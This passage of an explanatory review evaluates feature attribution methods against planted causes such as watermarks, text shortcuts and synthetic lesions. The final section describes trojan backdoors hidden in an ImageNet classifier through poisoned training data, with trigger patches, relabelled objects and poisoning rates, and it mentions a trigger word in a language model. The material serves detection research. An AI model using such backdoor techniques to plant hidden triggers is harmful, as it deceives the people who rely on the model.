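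The preprint also reports instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveys. A dataset counts as unstable if even one correlated pair reverses more than 10% of the time, so datasets with many features have many more pairs that could meet the threshold. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

### Shuffling one feature of a correlated pair

Permutation importance, a popular method, measures a model's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature's values across rows and recording how much the model's error rises. For the model ½X₁ + ½X₂ at ρ = 0.99, shuffling X₁ raises the error by 1 − ρ/2 = 0.505, and shuffling X₂ raises it by ρ/2 = 0.495. These results are sensible for a model that uses both features equally.

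They are sensible because the model is linear everywhere. X₁ and X₂ typically differ by about 0.14 in the original data and by about 1.4 after shuffling, so most shuffled rows are unlike any in the training data. Other models may behave erratically on such rows, as they may with independent sampling for Shapley values. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argued in 2021 that shuffling forces a model to extrapolate, so the score partly reflects how the model behaves where it had no training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions shuffled tables that contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

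In another example, they fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to Boston house prices, then calculated SHAP values, which also involve mixing feature values from different rows. For a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, which the model had priced at 6.0, one feature received a SHAP value of 448. The model had predicted prices near −1,000 for some of the mixed inputs used to calculate that value. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

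As a remedy, Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricting the shuffling. They first rescale each feature so that it follows a normal distribution. They then predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add these back to the predictions and undo the rescaling. Someone's age can then change only to an age that is plausible given the rest of the row.

They tested this on simulated data that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou designed. The label is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and only X₁ and X₂ are correlated. The table shows what Borgonovo and colleagues count as the true importance of each feature.

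| Feature | Weight | True importance at ρ = 0 | True importance at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| X₃, X₄ and X₅ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| X₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| X₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| X₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| X₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

(The values for X₃ to X₁₀ should be the same in both columns, since those features are independent of X₁ and X₂. All the nonzero ones are about 5% higher at ρ = 0.9, which looks like a numerical error.)

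At ρ = 0, ordinary permutation matched these values for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network. At ρ = 0.9, the scores of X₁ and X₂ stayed close to 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network but rose for the forest. Restricted permutation brought the scores for the linear model and the neural network close to the stated true value of 0.033, while the forest's scores varied more.

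Whether 0.167 was wrong depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how much the linear model relies on each feature, X₁ and X₃ should score equally, because their true weights are the same and the model predicted almost perfectly (R² of about 0.99). The value of 0.033 instead measures what X₁ contributes that X₂ and the other features could not supply. Only the forest's inflated score is clearly an extrapolation error. The simulation also favoured the new method. The method's guarantee requires the features to depend on each other as correlated normal variables do, and the simulated features were generated that way.

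### Removal tests with duplicates

Deleting a feature can mislead even when the model's output on the altered input is perfectly well defined. When both inputs of an OR are present, as noted earlier, deleting either one alone changes nothing. With independent features, some inputs contain only one of the two, and those inputs reveal that the model uses both. If the features are exact duplicates, no such input exists. Here are three models for two features that are always both 0 or both 1:

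| Model | Output when both are 1 | After deleting the first | After deleting the second | After deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR: at least one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND: both are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models give the same answers on every input in the data, so accuracy can't tell them apart. A tester who deletes one feature at a time would conclude that the OR model uses neither. Deleting both features shows that each model depends on the pair, but it no longer tells the models apart.

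ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The tester removes an attribution method's highest-ranked features from all the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. A big fall is supposed to mean that the method found the important features. Retraining makes inputs without those features familiar to the new model, but it also lets the model learn to use other features that carry the same information.

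Suppose a model outputs X₁ and an attribution method correctly ranks X₁ first. As in the earlier comparison of measures, removing X₁ and refitting increases the error by 1 − ρ², while removing X₂ doesn't increase it. At ρ = 0.99, the scores of a correct ranking and a wrong one therefore differ by only about 0.02.

If the original model had used only X₂, a faithful method would rank X₂ first. After X₂ was removed, the retrained model would learn to use X₁ and predict perfectly, so ROAR would give the faithful method the lowest possible score. A method that wrongly ranked X₁ first would score higher. After removing a feature, ROAR tests only the retrained model, so it measures which information is hard to replace in the data.

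### What each remedy counts as correct

The simplest remedy is to score correlated features as a group, as Aas and colleagues suggested. In the least-squares example, the total weight of X₁ and X₂ is about seven times as stable as either weight alone. In the table of duplicates, deleting the whole group gives the expected result for all three models. However, even a correct group score doesn't show which feature in the group the model uses.

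A second remedy keeps the features separate but averages their attributions over many models. *The Attribution Impossibility* calls its version DASH and recommends at least 25 models. For interchangeable features the average tends towards a tie, so the ranking becomes more stable but no longer orders them. On simulated data with ρ = 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced reversals within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, it reduced them only from 45% to 30%. The preprint reports that these reversals fell to zero with averages of 50 models, but only 50 models were trained, so every average probably used the same ones, which would make reversals impossible. By the preprint's formula, this pair would need about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5%.

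Averaging also makes the explanation describe a group of models instead of a single one. The preprint simulates a lender with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trains 25 models on the same task. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% would get a different main reason for rejection depending on which model the lender used. Averaging gives every applicant one stable reason, but a single model rejected the applicant, and it may have done so for a different reason. In the least-squares example, averaging over many training sets would give weights close to 1 and 0, which correctly identify the cause but don't describe a particular model with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. For debugging a deployed model, the preprint suggests reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning.

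Disentangled Feature Importance, which Du and colleagues based on the classical division of explained variance, credits shared information to every feature that carries it. It converts the features into independent ones, measures how much each of these contributes to the prediction, and distributes that contribution among the original features according to how strongly each varies with the independent feature.

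Du and colleagues tested this with ten features and a label equal to 5X₁ plus noise, where X₂ is correlated with X₁ and the variance to be explained is 25. When the correlation ρ is 0.2, the classical formula gives X₁ a score of 24.5 and X₂ a score of 0.5. When ρ is 0.8, the scores are 17 and 8. Dropping X₁ and refitting gives X₁ a score of 24 at ρ = 0.2 but only 9 at ρ = 0.8. The simulations, with 2,000 examples and 100 repetitions, followed the same pattern. All the measures identified X₁ at the weaker correlation. At the stronger one, the drop-and-refit score of X₁ shrank, while the new measure still gave X₁ at least 16 and gave X₂ some credit.

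In a planted-cause test, the credit for X₂ would be an error. Du and colleagues intend it, and say that a high score doesn't mean a feature is indispensable. The score also depends on the choice of independent features. For exact duplicates, one choice they show gives each feature all of the explained variance. The classical formula gives each feature half as ρ approaches 1, and drop-and-refit gives both zero.

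The last family of measures uses accumulated local effects. The tester divides a feature's range into narrow intervals and, for each row, moves the feature only from one end of its interval to the other, so the altered rows stay close to real ones. Borgonovo and colleagues derived two importance scores from these steps. The first depends heavily on the width of the intervals, and its estimates were far from their true values. The second averages the squared slope of the output. At ρ = 0.9 it gave X₁ and X₂ the same importance as X₃, X₄ and X₅, as it would if no features were correlated. This result matches the weights, though not the values Borgonovo and colleagues treat as true.

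The differences are easiest to see when we apply the measures to three models of the original example, where the label is X₁ and ρ = 0.99. Each pair gives the scores of X₁ and X₂, in that order.

| Measure | Model uses only X₁ | Model uses half of each | Model uses only X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2 and 0 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0 and 1.98 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.04 and 0 | 0.02 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
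| Remove and retrain | 0.02 and 0 | 0.02 and 0 | 0.02 and 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| Average squared slope | 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 1 |

Removing a feature and retraining gives the same scores for all three models, as does disentangled importance, because both methods describe the data. Du and colleagues prove that conditional permutation and retraining measure the same quantity, apart from a factor of two, when the model is the best possible predictor. For other models they can differ. The model in the last column depends entirely on X₂, but conditional permutation gives X₂ a score of zero because a replacement value drawn to fit X₁ predicts the label just as well as the original. Measuring the change in the output instead of the error would give X₂ a score of only 0.04, compared with 2 under ordinary permutation.

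Only ordinary permutation and the squared slope reflect what the model uses in all three columns. A developer who wants to know whether a network uses the timestamp needs one of these, or a direct test that changes only the timestamp. But ordinary permutation has the extrapolation problem, and a slope can be zero where the output has levelled off, as in the one-feature model that motivated Integrated Gradients.

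## Could a method pass by highlighting whatever stands out?

Most planted causes are easy to see. The watermarks, coloured blocks and white boxes in earlier tests are brighter than their surroundings or have sharper edges, so a method that highlighted bright or sharp-edged areas would find them. The same method would also highlight them for a network that had never learned to use them, but this can't be detected in a test that includes only networks that rely on them.

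A negative control, such as the scene network that Yang and Kim trained, can reveal when a method highlights whatever stands out, but a planted-mark test can easily look complete without one.

### The watermark on the horses

One of the best-known discoveries made with an attribution method involves a watermark that no researcher planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network pretrained on a much larger collection. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%.

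The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright mark. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the mark from a horse photograph, and it detected a horse when they added the mark to a picture of a sports car in a meadow. They called this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

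Removing and adding the mark shows that the classifier used it, regardless of how reliable LRP is. It doesn't show whether LRP highlighted the mark because the classifier used it. The deep network serves as an informal negative control for that question, because removing the mark changed neither its prediction nor its LRP map. But the two models were of different kinds, the researchers used different LRP rules for each, and the evidence is example images and average maps rather than a score on the mark.

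In another experiment in the same paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Breakout, saved each one at 200 stages of training, and computed LRP maps for the same recorded frames at every stage. Attribution rose first for the ball, then for the paddle, and later for the tunnels that skilled players dig through the wall, as the networks learned to dig them. Because the frames stayed the same, these shifts must have come from the networks. Gradient maps never highlighted the tunnels.

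### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a method's saliency maps depend on the model. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps barely change, they can't help anyone find out what a network has learned.

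Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In the first test, the maps from both failing methods stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random.

Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient gave mixed results. The signs of their scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute values stayed similar, and a bird in the photograph was still visible in the map after much of the network had been randomized.

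The multiplication explains why. If pixel i has the value xᵢ, and its gradient gᵢ is random with the same typical size at every pixel, the expected absolute score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i\, g_i| = |x_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,|g_i| \;\propto\; |x_i|$$

On average, the map is a copy of the image. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the pixel's value, so it behaves similarly.

A network's structure can also make edges stand out in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer. The network slides a small filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter results are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces a map that traces outlines. The researchers found that some saliency maps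 looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness.

Researchers still use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the first on a newer kind of image network. But passing shows only that a method's maps change when someone destroys what the network has learned, whereas a developer needs to tell whether a working network relies on a timestamp.

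### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The February 2026 study by Clark and colleagues makes that comparison. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and created three versions of the data. In the first, a watermark (a pale, translucent logo with some text) appears on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helps predict the label. In the second, it appears on half of each class, so it doesn't help predict the label. The third has no watermarks.

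They trained 25 networks on each version, combining five random splits of the data with five random initialisations. The table shows the average AUROC on three kinds of test images.

| Training images | Tested with mark mostly on dogs | Tested with mark on half of each class | Tested without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Mark on half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
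| No marks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row must have used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. The networks in the second row did about equally well on all three kinds of test images.

Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for all pixels in the image. This ratio is the watermark's share of attribution as a multiple of the share expected by chance.

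These are the average ratios for watermarked images, with cats and dogs combined:

| Method | Trained with mark mostly on dogs | Trained with mark on half of each class | Trained without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector (no model) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
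| The image itself (no model) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

(Deconvolution is another name for DeConvNet, and LRP-αβ is a variant of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately.)

Every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of network. In images without the watermark, the same area scored only 1.0 to 1.2. This was true even for the networks that had learned to use the watermark, although its absence made a cat more likely. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

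Integrated Gradients highlighted the watermark whether or not the network used it. The watermark covers 12% of the image, but it received about 22% of the attribution in the networks that used it, about 20% in those for which it predicted nothing, and 29% in those that had never seen it. Without the last two groups as controls, the method would have looked fairly good, because 22% is nearly twice the chance level. A developer who took a highlighted watermark as a sign that the network had learned a shortcut would have been most misled by the networks trained without it.

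Clark and colleagues also found that, across all three kinds of network, whether the test image had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these ratios, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training, rather than appearing on half the images in each class, explained only 2% to 3%. They conclude that the methods respond mainly to salience, meaning how much something stands out in the image, and only slightly to what the network has learned.

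### Reversing the colours

A pale watermark is brighter than its surroundings and full of sharp edges, and either property could lead a method to highlight it. To separate the two explanations, Clark and colleagues kept the same pictures but reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the lightest, and trained new networks. The watermark was as informative as before, and the networks performed almost exactly as well.

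With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the effect reversed, and adding the watermark now lowered the area's ratio. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal, except in the networks trained without watermarks, where the ratio did not visibly change. The watermark's information and edges were unchanged, so neither can explain the reversal. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area a higher ratio, which suggests that they respond more to edges or other visible structure.

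Multiplying by pixel values explains much of the reversal in the 2018 results. If a watermark brightens a pixel from 0.3 to 0.8, a method that multiplies by the pixel's value will tend to give it a higher score. With reversed coding, the same pixel goes from 0.7 to 0.2, and the pixel's score tends to fall.

For Integrated Gradients, the reversal may reflect the choice of baseline more than any general tendency to highlight bright objects. A baseline of zero is a black image under the usual coding but a white one under the reversed coding, and a pale watermark differs a lot from black but only a little from white. This is still a problem for developers, because a choice of baseline that has nothing to do with the network can determine whether the method highlights the watermark.

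### Changing the lightness of whole images

In their second study, Clark and colleagues altered lightness instead of adding a watermark. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the data, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In another, they darkened a quarter and lightened a quarter of each class. In the third, they gave all images the same standard distribution of lightness. The networks trained on the first version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class.

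Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in lightened images and less in darkened ones, whichever version the network had been trained on. The change affects the whole image, so the methods can't be responding to an outline, as they could with a logo. Darkness predicted "animal" just as well as lightness predicted "vehicle", so a difference in information can't explain the result. The two changes were equally new to the networks trained on standard images, so novelty can't explain it either.

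Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened images when lightness had predicted the class, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise. A faithful method should behave roughly this way, so the conclusion about salience doesn't apply equally to every method in this study.

### Is the effect of training really so small?

The figure of 2% to 3% understates how sensitive the methods are to training. It pools images with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those two groups inflates the total variation. For watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that training explained roughly 9% to 19% of the variation. All five methods also gave the watermark more importance when it had predicted the class in training than when it had appeared on half the images in each class, and chance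 can't plausibly explain this (p < 10⁻¹⁶).

Even so, the effect is too small to be much use in practice. Suppose we pick one watermarked image's ratio at random from each of these two kinds of network, and the ratios are roughly normally distributed. The ratio from the network that used the watermark would be higher about 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method. A developer usually has just one network and nothing to compare it with. These ratios are also averages over five networks, so maps from a single network would probably be less reliable.

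Taking absolute values may hide a larger difference. Suppose four watermark pixels score +1, +1, +1 and +1 in one network, and +1, −1, +1 and −1 in another. The total absolute attribution is 4 in both, but the pixels together push the first network towards "dog" and have no net effect on the second. Clark and colleagues used absolute values to measure importance regardless of class. The 2018 tests suggest that this choice matters, since randomising the weights quickly changed the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores but left the absolute map recognisable.

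### Did the control networks ignore the watermark?

A good negative control needs a network that doesn't react to the watermark, and neither kind of control network clearly qualifies. A network trained with the watermark on half of each class may learn to use it as a suppressor, subtracting it from the image of the animal underneath, and a faithful map could then highlight it. A network trained without watermarks can't have learned this, but the watermark may still change its output because it is unfamiliar.

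We can roughly check how much the watermark affected each network by comparing its AUROC on clean images with its AUROC when half of the images in each class have the watermark. AUROC fell by 0.073 for the networks that had learned to use the watermark, by 0.027 for those trained without it, and by less than 0.01 for those trained with it on half of each class. The unfamiliar watermark did affect the networks trained without it, so some attribution to it was justified. But these networks had the highest ratios for the watermark, even though their AUROC fell much less than that of the networks that relied on it. AUROC measures only how well a network ranks the images, so a better check would measure how much its output for each image changes when the watermark is added.

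### Which methods does the result apply to?

Clark and colleagues tested only one type of convolutional network in each study and mostly used the methods' default settings. They left out LIME, occlusion, and the two methods that most clearly passed the 2018 tests, gradients and Grad-CAM. Three of the five methods they did test multiply by the pixel's value or nearly do so. Their paper's title, which attributes machine-learning explanations in general to salience, is therefore broader than the evidence.

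The horse study also contains conflicting evidence. Its deep network ignored the copyright mark, and LRP-αβ, with the same settings that Clark and colleagues used, did not highlight the mark. The mark was in a corner and the network had learned from far more photographs, so several differences could explain the conflict. Running the 2026 test on a pretrained network would help settle it. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published reply or independent replication.

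Salience could partly explain why SHAP gave larger watermarks a higher share of the attribution in the bird photographs. It does not so easily explain why that share rose as the networks became more accurate, since the watermark stayed the same size during training. SHAP therefore probably did respond to what the networks had learned, but only a comparison with a control network could show how much of the watermark's share depended on what they had learned.

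## Do benchmark results carry over to real data and unknown causes?

A developer might use a planted-cause benchmark to choose an attribution method, then use that method to look for shortcuts in a new network. The choice is sound only if the benchmark's ranking of methods holds on other models and data. Finding shortcuts in the new network is also harder than in the benchmark, because the developer has to notice something odd in an attribution map without knowing what to look for.

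### Rankings on text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words in three collections of English text: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one invented word means label 0 and another means label 1. In the second, these words indicate the label only if a third invented word is also present. In the third, both words appear and their order determines the label. Real shortcuts can also involve several words. The researchers mention classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone means little.

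The researchers added the shortcut words to copies of existing texts and labelled each copy by its shortcut, regardless of what the text said. They then trained BERT and an LSTM (an older network that reads text one word at a time). On new texts with a shortcut, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. As with the randomly labelled bird photographs, a model could only do this well by using the planted cause, which here was the added words.

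Both models represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a vector. The plain gradient method in the table scores a word by the length of its gradient vector. Gradient × input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the word's vector and adds the products. The table gives precision on the single sentences, counting only as many top-scoring words as the shortcut has, which is one or two.

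| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

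Plain gradients were almost perfect on BERT but found only about half of the words in two-word shortcuts on the LSTM. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. A developer who chose a method by its score on one model could easily have picked the worst method for the other.

Success on the simplest shortcut also did not reliably predict success on more complex ones. On the LSTM, gradient × input found the single planted word every time in all three collections, but its precision fell to 0.35 on full reviews when the shortcut required a second word. Each of these figures comes from a single trained model, and the beer-review experiment showed that results from one network can be misleading. Still, plain gradients did much better on BERT than on the LSTM for every two-word shortcut in every collection, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

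Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking the vector's length, precision on the single planted word fell from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled. They blame averaging for the low score in another study, which found the planted word only 12–13% of the time.

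Integrated Gradients also did poorly in two 2025 tests described earlier, one with actors' names in GPT-2 and one with the trigger word "Bumfuzzle" in a small language model. So its weakness on text is probably not limited to BERT, although it did well on the LSTM.

### Rankings on images

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, from handwritten digits to large photographs. Most of its metrics remove or restore pixels and measure the change in the model's output, so the study provides only indirect evidence about planted causes.

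The most detailed comparison was between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which takes much more computation. DeepSHAP scored better for 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs on most metrics, but DeepLIFT scored better for most images of handwritten digits on almost every metric. The networks differed as well as the images, so either could have caused the reversal.

The digit and clothing datasets allow a fairer comparison, because their images are the same size and Gevaert and colleagues used the same small architecture for both. On the digits, most methods clearly beat random maps on nearly every metric. On the clothing, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the methods related to Grad-CAM did significantly worse than the others. Changing the data can therefore affect which methods look good, even when the architecture stays the same.

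In one of their metrics, the cause is roughly known, because the tester pastes in a patch designed to fool the network and measures how well the attribution covers it. Methods that produce coarse maps tended to do best on this metric, while methods that produce fine-grained maps tended to do better when the tester deleted pixels. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the patch metric may favour coarse maps because it treats the whole patch as equally important, although the network may need only a few of its pixels. Arras and colleagues made the same objection to IoU. So a ranking based on a known region may not match one based on deletion, even for the same network and images.

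Gevaert and colleagues recommend measuring the methods again for each new use. Cai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the best method and settings still depend on the type of input, the architecture and the number of features.

### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Benchmark data can also be made more like the data a developer cares about. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that designers can often generate data that resemble real observations in some respects and still have a known answer. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) did this with brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. They added three to five artificial lesions at random places in each image and trained networks to tell regular lesions from irregular ones, the same task as in the PatternLocal test.

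The networks had already learned either to classify ordinary photographs or to tell men's brain scans from women's. Oliveira and colleagues then retrained one to five of each network's five blocks of convolutional layers on the lesions. All the networks were more than 90% accurate except those with only one retrained block.

Attribution methods scored very differently on the same network, even on images it had classified correctly. Scores also depended strongly on the network's earlier task and on how many layers the researchers had retrained. More accurate networks tended to score better, but these effects remained after the researchers corrected for accuracy. The networks that had learned from photographs were more accurate as a group, but in the published examples their maps highlighted more of the brain's ordinary structure, especially with Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation.

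A developer who starts from a ready-made network would therefore need to test methods on that same network, retrained to the same extent. But this test is realistic mostly in how its images look. The lesions are placed at random and their shape doesn't depend on the patient, so nothing else in the scan predicts the label, though the researchers point out that the tissue around a lesion could still act as a suppressor. In real patients, lesions vary with age and other signs of disease.

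### When nobody names the cause

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies how a developer searches for a spurious correlation they don't already know about. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

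They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted a signal in the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check what a trained network f relied on, they took images that it did not assign to that class, j, and added the signal. Their score is the fraction of these images that moved into the class:

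$$\Pr\big[\,f(x \text{ with the signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x \text{ without it}) \ne j\,\big]$$

They counted a network as relying on the signal if this score exceeded 0.85. Control networks had to score below 0.1 for every signal and every class. This is stronger evidence than they had for the dogs and birds in 2020, because it tests the trained network directly. It shows that the signal can override everything else in an image, but not that the network ignores the bones when the signal is present. The answer key still assigns all the attribution to the signal.

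The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images matched a mask of the tag, using the 2020 study's measure of visual similarity. Two random images score almost 0 on this measure.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, control | Knees, network uses tag | Knees, control | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
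| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag in networks that used it, but also in networks that hardly reacted to it. For dogs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better in the control networks than in the networks that used it. In their 2026 watermark study, Clark and colleagues found a similar result using a different measure and mostly different methods.

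The blurred background was harder to find. Similarity to the mask was only 0.13 to 0.35, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal such signals even to someone who is looking for them. Zhou and colleagues also found faint marks hard to detect. However, in another table of their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues report 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. They don't explain the difference, so the result for blur is less secure than the result for tags.

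To imitate a search for an unknown signal, the researchers then compared maps for images without any signal. If a network that relies on the tag produces the same maps for these images as a control network, the maps can't reveal that reliance. For gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the similarity between the two kinds of network's maps was only 0.32 to 0.42 in the tag experiments, which is weak on the paper's own scale. This suggests that the maps differed, but the tag may not be the reason, because two networks trained on identical data may also produce different maps. The paper doesn't report how similar the maps of two control networks are. An engineer with only one network couldn't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't show a tag.

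### What people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

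| Participants saw | No warning, normal network | No warning, network with shortcut | Warning, normal network | Warning, network with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had a warning and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty network. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning. This is fair if success means rejection, but the SmoothGrad maps seem to have made people more cautious. People who saw them gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 among people who saw only predictions. Median ratings also don't measure how many people spotted the signal.

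LIME's explanations helped most of the students in the wolf-and-husky study notice the snow, but snow is an obvious thing to suspect in a picture of a wolf, and many had already suspected it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* suggests, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

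Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who already suspect a visible signal to compute attributions on images that contain it, for the class it predicts. But these developers can test directly whether the model relies on the signal, as the researchers do with their reliance score.

### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

Security researchers also plant causes, by building trojans into networks. A trojan is a behaviour added by altering a network's training data, so that a particular trigger produces a chosen output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) hid 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. With one of them, the network classified pictures as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when they had a smiley-face patch anywhere in them.

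The test covered 16 attribution methods on the four triggers that were patches, using two networks and 100 images. Each patch was 64 pixels square in a 224-pixel-square image, so it covered about 8% of the picture. Each map was scored by its correlation with a mask of the patch, and this score was compared with that of an edge detector.

Of the 16 methods tested, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Gradients, LIME and three others beat it modestly on average, and the remaining ten did not. Five of the six methods that beat it alter the input and record the output. The 2026 watermark study tested none of these six, so its poor results may not apply to them.

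Like IoU, this correlation penalises a faithful map that covers only part of the patch. Occlusion is well suited to a patch of moderate size, but Casper and colleagues also warn that it tends to work poorly on very small features, large features and sets of features.

They add that finding a trojan may be much easier than finding a real fault, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. For example, besides patches, their triggers included objects that occur naturally in photographs. For these they changed only the labels, such as by relabelling pictures containing a fork as "cicada".

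| Trigger | Share of training images altered | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a smiley | 1 in 3,000 | 92% to 98% |
| Natural object, such as a fork | about 1 in 1,500 | 31% to 43% |

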